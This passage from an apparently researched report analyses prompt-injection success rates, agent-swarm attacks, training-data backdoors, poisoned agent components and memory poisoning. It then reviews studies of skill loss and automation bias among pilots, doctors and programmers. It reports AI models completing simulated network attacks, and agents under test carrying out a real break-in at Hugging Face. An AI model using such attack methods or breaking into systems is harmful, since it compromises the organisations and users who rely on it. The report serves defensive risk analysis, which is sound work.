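| Browsing | 10 | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Browsing | 10 | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

In the coding test without safeguards, fewer than 6 attempts in 1,000 succeeded against Opus 5, yet about a third of the scenarios gave way at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

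1 − (1 − p)^n

If every attempt had the same 0.0056 chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would succeed in about 67 percent of scenarios. The actual share was 13 of 40, or 33 percent, so the successes must have clustered in certain scenarios. A company can't tell from the average success rate whether its own use of the model resembles those scenarios or the ones where all 200 attempts failed.

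Resistance to attacks has improved quickly. VentureBeat reported that when Claude Opus 4.6, whose system card appeared in February 2026, operated a graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. Those last two figures equal 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so this was probably the same computer-operation test in which Opus 5 failed once.

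In the browser test, the safeguards seem to have helped more than the improvement in the model. Attacks succeeded against Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, in 71 of the 129 scenarios without the safeguards and in none with them. If the scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, zero successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. In the same month, four research teams compromised AI agents within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, among the targets.

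### Stronger attackers and repeated attacks

A model's success rate also depends on who is attacking it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had groups of AI agents search for text that would make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. The agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 synthetic scenarios. The researchers switched off the Gemini models' external defences, so the results describe the models alone.

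Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust, resisting in 87 percent of scenarios through 150 attempts and in 66 percent through the full 320. Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1 percent. The attackers in this test tried to trigger harmless actions chosen at random, so a model that gave way might still have refused a plainly harmful one. A similar attacker, using at most 25 attempts, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against the older Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's defences on.

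The difference between attackers is more worrying than any single rate, because a model that nobody has altered can become less secure as better attackers appear. Argon resisted through 150 attempts in practically every scenario when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 87 percent when they ran on Argon itself. The same change of attacker cut 3.8 Flash's resistance from 73 to 34 percent. Attacks carried over from the Gray Swan contest succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models, and a company that looked only at that figure would think the problem nearly solved.

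A large number of test attacks gives less assurance if many of them use the same technique. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model on successful attacks from two automated tools to make it more resistant. After training on 7,132 attacks from one tool, attacks still succeeded in up to 19 of 40 difficult tasks (47.5 percent). After training on 4,282 attacks from the other, they succeeded in up to 11 (27.5 percent). These numbers are small, but the larger collection did worse in three of the four set-ups tested. The researchers think it mostly contained rewordings of a few tricks. A vendor that claims to have tested its product against thousands of attacks should also report how many different techniques they involved.

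### Poisoned data and tampered components

An attacker who poisons a model's training data can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular phrase or other input triggers it. Ordinary testing may well miss it, because the testers don't know the trigger.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls some percentage of the training data. Under that assumption, large models would be hard to poison because they learn from so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch on data that included poisoned documents. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

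The number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with the size of the dataset, although the largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest. If the attack had required a fixed percentage of the data, the number would have grown in the same proportion. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training that adapts a model to a company's own purposes. The researchers placed the documents in the training data themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how difficult that step would be for an outsider. The models were also much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

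Attackers can also tamper with the add-ons that agents use. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the vendor Ox Security scanned 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. These included MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools, and "skills", which teach an agent how to do a task. Among the components that Ox flagged as suspicious, 22 percent of the MCP servers and 26 percent of the skills contained prompt injection or poisoned tools. The share among all components is presumably far lower. None of the flagged skills ran malicious code at installation, so a scanner that looked only for such code would have missed them.

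Attackers can also target the memory that some assistants keep between conversations. In *memory poisoning*, they plant a false fact or an instruction that the assistant may act on weeks later. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that mainly security researchers, rather than criminals, have used it so far.

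### One flaw and many users

When many organisations use the same model, an attack that works on one of them may work on all. Anthropic notes that a single text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it, so the attacker does not need to pick a target. Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Dziemian and colleagues found strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Attacks from the 2025 competition succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which were not part of the competition.

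A second AI supplier is therefore a less dependable backup against prompt injection than against an outage at the first supplier, but it still has some value. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 attacks that beat Qwen, a freely downloadable model, but failed against every closed commercial model tested. The tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also suggests that many attacks which work on one leading model fail on another.

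### AI as attacker and defender

AI also helps attackers break into networks in more conventional ways. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this with The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

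The change from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself. Two equally good models that each finish about half of their attempts on average would still differ by three or more successes over 10 attempts about a quarter of the time. The newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is a better sign of progress because no model had finished it before.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a test that involves about 20 machines. In July 2026, it found that GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses its service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

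Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a later and separate security evaluation carried out with OpenAI, supports these findings. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. AISI cautions that its simulated networks are small and undefended, and that the model starts with access to them. A real intruder would have to get in first and then avoid the people and software watching for intrusions. Even so, in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

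Defenders can use the same models to search their own code for flaws before attackers see it. The security company Palo Alto Networks began testing Claude Mythos in April as a launch partner in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and CyberScoop reports that the company reached conclusions similar to AISI's about the jump in capability. Shared models also help defenders because one improvement by the developer protects every customer who moves to the new version. Attackers tend to fail several times before they succeed, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls as an early warning.

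The argument that AI helps defenders is weaker when it comes to repairing flaws. The results from AISI and Irregular count the attacks a model can complete, but don't measure how soon anyone fixes a flaw after finding it. Faster discovery helps defenders only if they fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. AI may well speed up both finding and fixing mistakes in ordinary code. Prompt injection has no equivalent fix, so defenders have to keep improving the model and limiting what it may do.

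### How often attacks succeed in deployment

Laboratory tests measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it, but not how often people try or how often their attempts reach a system worth attacking. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation that led up to the attack and told them exactly which action to aim for. They describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks and say they are not real-world frequencies. Real attackers usually know less about their target, and repeated attempts may get them detected.

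Tests can also understate the danger. Participants in that contest could not build up an attack over several exchanges, as a patient attacker could. A system card reports results only for the set-ups the developer chose to test, but criminals can look for the most poorly defended company.

A small success rate can look harmless to one company and still be a serious problem across many. Suppose a company's agent reads 1,000 emails a day, one email in 10,000 carries an attack, and each attack has the 0.2 percent chance of succeeding that Anthropic measured for a single attempt against Opus 5. The company would suffer a successful attack about once in 5,000 days, or 14 years. If 10,000 companies ran the same agent, about two attacks a day would succeed. At the 3.1 percent measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, one company would suffer a successful attack about every 11 months. The email figures are invented,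 and the true ones could be very different. Real successes would also cluster, because an attacker who found a text that worked would send it to many companies.

### From compromise to shutdown

After discovering a compromise, an organisation has to decide whether it can still use the system. If one malicious email misled an agent, for example, staff may be able to delete the message, withdraw the agent's access to payments and carry on. Companies don't switch off email every time an employee falls for a fraudulent message, and they will probably keep using agents after many prompt injections.

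The system will probably be out of use for longer if the organisation doesn't know what the attacker changed. Restarting an assistant won't remove a false memory, so someone has to examine what it has stored. A backdoor in the model would also survive a restart, and the organisation would have to retrain or replace the model. If the problem came from a connector that runs on its publisher's servers, the organisation may be unable to inspect the code. Until it knows what was changed, it can't rely on the system's output.

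The shutdown can also require more people than an ordinary outage. If an agent approves 500 invoices a day and a clerk can check 50, ten clerks can do the agent's work during an outage. But if an attacker has been influencing the agent for 20 working days before anyone notices, the company also has 10,000 past approvals to review. Clearing them within 20 working days would take ten more clerks, doubling the staff needed. Good records can reduce the review considerably, which is one reason to follow David C's advice to log the system's inputs, outputs and actions. If the log shows that the attacker's text reached the agent only once, the clerks can limit the review to what happened afterwards.

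A company without a human fallback or any other backup has a strong reason to keep using an AI system that it knows an attacker has influenced, because the alternative is to stop work. An attacker who understands this may not need to stay hidden, and could demand money from the company. People who can take over allow the company to switch the system off and keep working, provided that they can do the work unaided and recognise false approvals that an attacker designed to look genuine.

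## Experiments on skill loss and taking over from automation

A person may take over badly from an automated system because they have lost the skill or never learned it. Even a skilled person can struggle if they don't know what the system has been doing. People can also accept the system's mistakes while it is still running. These problems need different remedies. A thorough handover helps an expert who has missed the last few hours, but not someone who can't do the job. Experimenters can tell the problems apart by removing the system's assistance, or by introducing errors into it, and observing what people do.

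### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people who navigated using an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend decisions. When the system failed, people who knew less about the current situation took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris thought their awareness was poor mainly because they had switched from making decisions to watching the system make them. Gan and Gan note that this problem is separate from lost skill. It can arise within a single session and presumably ends once the person has caught up.

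If passivity is the cause, it should help to leave people part of the work. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation for this reason. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, count it among the studies that favour such levels. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students who were new to the task supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group found and managed faults without help. The others had an aid that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the necessary actions, or one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The aids improved performance while they were available. When the students had to return to manual work, the problems appeared among those who had used the last aid, which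 most resembles an AI agent whose user only clicks to approve.

In an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite. People recovered better from a failure when they had used the most automated aid, apparently because they spent more time checking its diagnoses. However, the comparison is hard to interpret because that aid gave people a fixed period to veto its actions and because participants improved a lot with practice.

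People might also stay aware by taking manual control from time to time. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis, tested 30 people at five levels of automation and varied how the session was divided between manual and automated control. The division of time had little effect on awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, though it changed how heavy the workload felt. Bainbridge suggested a manual period in every shift to preserve skill over a career, so this result doesn't count against her suggestion.

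### Pilots without their usual automation

Airline pilots seem to keep their ability to control an aircraft by hand much better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a NASA simulator. The researchers switched off different parts of the conventional automation, and a copilot working for them did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

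During arrival at the airport, pilots using the autopilot strayed significantly from 4 of 48 assigned speeds and 1 of 48 assigned altitudes. When they flew by hand from the basic instruments, they strayed from 7 speeds and 5 altitudes, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they practised flying this way even sometimes. They did worse in the missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown conditions, they strayed from 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

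The pilots then had to navigate by radio beacons, without the computer that normally follows the route, which none of them practised. All but one could still tune the equipment and all but one reached the beacon, so they had not forgotten how to operate it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then failed to fly the published heading, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error. Most of the serious mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out the aircraft's position and decide what to do next.

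The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the warnings that would have identified the fault. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong. The five who did not check the other altimeters all strayed from their altitude, as did 7 of the 11 who checked. In another test, every airspeed reading was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots followed the readings until the stall warning went off. Half of the pilots resolved the problem after at most two stall warnings, and the other half had between 4 and 13.

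Most of this is probably deskilling, at least for navigation. All 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly with radio beacons, and they had spent about 27 percent of their flying time, or roughly 4,800 hours each, in aircraft without a navigation computer. The evidence is weaker for instrument failures, because three pilots did not report considerable early training in them. Casner and colleagues could not measure how much skill anyone had lost, because they had neither the pilots' earlier scores nor a comparison group that had flown without automation. The pilots' errors fit the results of an older experiment. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots, tested them after four months without flying, and found that cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly while hand-eye skills had lasted.

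Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes during the flights, they asked pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The result also can't show that inattention during years of automated flight caused the skill to decline, since easily distracted pilots may navigate badly for that reason alone.

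### Skills that people never acquire

A trainee who relied on AI from the start may have no skill to lose. *Managing the Human Fallback* calls this "never-skilling", and calls learning the wrong thing "mis-skilling". To demonstrate deskilling, researchers need evidence that the same people were once better. Never-skilling is much easier to test for, because researchers can compare people who learned with AI and people who learned without it. Most recent experiments with AI systems make this comparison.

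*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, tested 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks using Trio and could search the web. A randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks when asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the ideas behind the library, reading code and finding errors in it.

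The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percent of the available marks, although the paper gives the gap as 17 percent. The gap is roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation, so the average AI user did worse than about 77 percent of the people who worked without AI. With 26 people in each group, the true effect could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

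The AI group was slightly faster on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The time limit may have made the difference look smaller, because four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it. In a pilot study of 20 people, who had less help with basic Python, the AI group was significantly faster but scored significantly worse.

The largest gap between the groups was on questions about finding errors, the skill a programmer needs most to take over from an AI system. The typical person without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think solving these problems unaided taught people how the library worked.

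The average also conceals large differences within the AI group. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
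| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the other twelve averaged about 69 percent. Judging by the gap between the two main groups, people without AI averaged about 67 percent, so half of the AI users seem to have learned as much as if they had worked alone. This doesn't show that telling trainees to ask for explanations would be enough to protect their learning, because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better or more interested programmers. Testing the advice would require randomly assigning people to different ways of using AI.

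The conditions probably encouraged people to delegate to the AI, since the researchers told them to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, and nobody needed Trio for a job. On the other hand, current coding agents require much less from the user than a chat window does, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to affect learning more. That is plausible, but they did not test an agent.

In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25 percent. The researchers had to move to a platform that allowed screen recording before they could rely on the comparison. Any company that wants to measure unaided performance could face the same problem.

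*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised mathematics with a GPT-4 tutor that worked like an ordinary chatbot. A second group used a guarded version, which drew on teachers' guidance and gave hints instead of the answer, and a third had no AI. Practice grades rose by 48 percent with the ordinary tutor and by 127 percent with the guarded one. The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary tutor scored 17 percent below the group that had practised without AI, while those who had used the guarded tutor did about as well as that group.

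The guards prevented most of the harm, but the students' large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam either. A company that judged trainees by their assisted work would have ranked both AI groups above students who could do as well or better alone. Because the students were still learning the material, their low scores are mainly evidence of never-skilling, and little evidence of how a qualified accountant would do after five years with an AI assistant.

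AI can also improve people's work without changing what they can do alone. Shen and Tamkin describe experiments in which AI improved people's writing, or allowed consultants without technical training to do data analysis, but the improvement disappeared when they worked without it. An organisation that has moved untrained people into technical jobs this way has no fallback for those jobs, even though nobody has lost a skill.

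Letting trainees choose how much help they get may not solve this. Poulidis and colleagues (2025), cited in *Managing the Human Fallback*, found that learners ask for too much help even when they understand the long-term harm. The guarded tutor is therefore a more promising model than a warning about over-reliance, because it limited how much help students could get.

### Following wrong advice

A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion may still read scans well alone. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong instead of right, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced radiologists, from 81 to 25 percent among the moderately experienced, and from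 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced.

The same radiologists did well when the suggestion was correct and badly when it was wrong, which is evidence of automation bias rather than deskilling. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so it doesn't establish how well the radiologists would have done without any suggestion, which is what matters for a human fallback.

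Part of the effect may not be specific to AI. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians interpreted chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Inaccurate advice made them less accurate whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert. If the effect also occurs with human advice, a second reviewer who sees the first one's conclusion may be misled in the same way.

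Earlier experiments with the life-support simulation suggest why people accept wrong answers. Between 21 and 75 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis from the aid, and most of those who did had not checked the other information. People were more likely to skip the checks if the aid had never failed during their training. Manzey and colleagues confirmed in their second experiment that a failure changes people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers does. Trainers could therefore include some deliberate errors, so that staff see the system fail during training.

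Checking isn't always enough, though. Some people in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment followed the aid even after looking at information that contradicted it, because they either discounted the information or failed to take it in. Changing the interface may help. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made users think before accepting a recommendation reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Users liked those designs less, so a company might be tempted to remove them.

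Automation bias causes harm before anyone takes over, because it can stop a reviewer from noticing that the system has silently failed or been compromised. Once the organisation switches the system off, there are no more suggestions to follow.

### Restoring skill through practice

Simulators let people practise without giving up the benefits of automation in daily work. Boet and colleagues (2011) found that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a high-fidelity simulator. In medical education more widely, Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice teaches specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and fault-finding, possibly on ordinary computers, which would be far cheaper than a full cockpit simulator.

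Practice has to resemble the problems people will face. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better in the three failures than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar faults. The comparison is weak because it used groups of only seven and nine pilots and relied on what they remembered, but it is a reason to test people on faults they haven't rehearsed.

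Casner and colleagues also consider asking pilots to monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can do this for long when the system rarely fails. Practice with the automation off avoids this problem because the pilot has to do the task.

These studies show that simulation can teach a skill and that some skills last, but not how quickly people who have lost a skill while using AI can regain it. To find out, researchers would have to confirm that people's skills had declined, give practice to a randomly chosen group of them, and then retest everyone without AI. Recovery time matters as much as the final score, because Gan and Gan assume in their models that retraining takes effect only after a delay.

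### Decay over years of work

An hour with a new programming library is too short to tell whether AI users who learn less from each task would eventually catch up. They might complete more tasks over a year and end up equally skilled. Or the gap might widen, because someone who never learned to find errors would keep passing them to the AI. Shen and Tamkin note that skills ideally form over months to years, and call for studies of new workers in real companies.

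Experienced staff may keep their skill for a long time because they learned it well before AI arrived, as the pilots kept their hand control. But they may lose less obvious parts of it, such as keeping track of a complicated case, without noticing. A controlled experiment would test staff before they began using AI, assign some to continue without it, and test everyone repeatedly over several years. Few employers would want to give up the benefits of AI for that long, some staff would leave, and the AI would change several times before the experiment ended.

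Gan and Gan propose following people at work, recording what they still do by hand and regularly testing how well they perform unaided. That would be more practical than a long randomised trial, but people who choose to keep practising may differ from those who do not. Observational studies of working doctors and pilots have the same weakness, although they include the experienced staff whom short experiments leave out. None of the experiments estimates how much of a skill people keep with each month of working with AI, which managers need to know to calculate how much skill to hold in reserve.

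## Field studies of doctors, pilots and accountants

The best-known field study of skill loss concerns doctors who used an AI system. The pilots and accountants discussed below used conventional automation.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can develop into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer, but the rate also depends on who the patients are. In the study below, doctors found adenomas in 35.6 percent of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8 percent of younger ones. If a clinic starts to see younger patients, its rate will fall even if its doctors are just as skilled.

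During a colonoscopy, detection software analyses the camera's picture and marks possible growths on the screen. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, it raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly use such software perform when it is off.

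The researchers studied four centres in Poland that introduced an AI system between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a trial. After that, the system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI from about three months before the introduction with those done without AI from about three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

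Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent). At the earlier rate, they would have found them in about 184 of the 648, so if the two groups were comparable, the doctors missed them in roughly 39 people. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but its true size is very uncertain.

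The harm this did is harder to judge. The number of advanced adenomas, the larger or more abnormal ones that are most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. The doctors found cancer in 6 patients before AI was introduced and in 8 afterward. They may have missed mainly small growths, but the study was too small to measure an effect on cancer.

Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that if a cyberattack makes the AI unavailable, doctors who have got used to it may do worse than they did before they had it.

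### Other explanations for the fall

The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59 between the two periods, which would lower the detection rate, but the share of men rose from 38.0 to 45.4 percent, which would raise it because men have more adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and whether the patient had alarm symptoms such as bleeding. After this adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after AI was introduced. That would reduce a detection rate of 28.4 percent to about 21.5 percent, so these differences explain none of the fall.

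Adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those done with AI. The additional patients may have had fewer adenomas, or more. Patients with alarm symptoms had a lower detection rate than the rest, so adding less urgent patients would not necessarily lower the rate. The reason for the examination might help to settle this, but it was unknown for 35 percent of patients before AI was introduced and 40 percent after.

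According to *The Institutional Window*, a corrigendum restores that variable, the reason for the colonoscopy, which the researchers had omitted. The regression table in the October 2025 issue of the journal already includes it, but the list of variables in the methods section does not. The correction may therefore make little difference to the result, but it cannot supply the missing records.

Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the increased workload could explain the fall, because busier doctors are more tired and have less time for each patient. The concern is reasonable, but the figures probably overstate the increase. They leave out screening colonoscopies, which the programme had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less than the number of diagnostic examinations. Budzyń and colleagues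 had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would show whether they were rushing.

In the second period, doctors using AI during colonoscopies found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than the 28.4 percent they had originally found without it. If the AI had added 8 points to their original rate, as the trials would suggest, they would have reached about 36 percent. A change in the patients or a heavier schedule could have lowered the rate both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that exposure to AI had also weakened the doctors' unaided work in the earlier trials, which made the AI look more helpful than it was. Both explanations fit these figures, but if the first is right, the doctors may have lost no skill.

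The fall also varied a great deal between centres, as the figures for unaided colonoscopies show:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the two centres with the highest rates may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal. That could explain why their rates fell the most, but it doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres. The result also depends heavily on a few doctors. The rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five women and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the fourteen men, and the men's drop could be chance. With so few doctors, this is weak evidence of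 a difference between men and women, but it is a good reason to repeat the study with more of them.

### Lost skill or changed habits

Even if AI caused the fall, lack of practice is unlikely to be the reason. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first. Osmani doubts that people with so many years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people who get used to a decision aid become less focused and less motivated when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used detection software.

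If that is right, regular unaided work does not always protect unaided performance. Requiring doctors to handle nearly half of all cases without AI would not have prevented the decline in Poland, because the doctors there were already doing that many.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When software reliably looks for growths, doctors may spend less effort watching every frame and more exposing the whole lining of the bowel or judging which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it.

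In the original paper, Budzyń and colleagues said they chose a short window to limit the effect of other changes over time, and thought it unlikely that the skills of such experienced doctors would otherwise change much within it. But in their reply to the published letters, they describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to find out whether the effect is real.

### Later studies of colonoscopy

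*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), has since found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies at three clinics, with each doctor working without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

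The researchers calculated the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. A polyp is any growth on the bowel lining, and an adenoma is one type.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced (more than 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

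The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, these doctors did about as well after the AI was removed as they had at the start. The small fall among experienced doctors could easily be due to chance. However, the confidence interval for that group extends down to a rate of about 23 percent, a fall of about 5 points. The trial makes a large lasting loss unlikely, but doesn't exclude one nearly as big as the fall in Poland.

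Both results could be correct, because the researchers measured unaided performance at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether because it had been taken away. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once people stop using AI. That would be much more reassuring for a hospital that loses its system for months than for one that loses it for two days.

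The studies also differ in other ways that could matter. Pedersen and colleagues did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors' decline may have been in finding polyps of that size. The AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable benefit, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors' final phase came on average 17 months after their first, and the skill they gained in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

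Two further studies give little sign of deskilling. Pedersen and colleagues describe research by Okumura and colleagues (2026), who found that doctors' detection without AI held steady over three years after a clinic introduced AI, and that the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about that research, calls it a "reassuring signal". However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could improve over three years for unrelated reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better later performance among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

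Together, these studies suggest that the Polish result is an early warning that nobody has yet confirmed. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in a random order. Such trials would separate the effect of the AI from the effects of other events, such as the suspension of a screening programme.

### Pilots and recent practice

Ebbatson and colleagues tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that how well they flew by hand was related to how much they had flown recently (*The Relationship Between Manual Handling Performance and Recent Flying Experience in Air Transport Pilots*, 2010).

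Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach, in which the pilot follows a radio signal down to the runway. Gan and Gan report that recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. A long-haul pilot can log thousands of hours while making only a few landings a month, and the autopilot flies for most of those hours.

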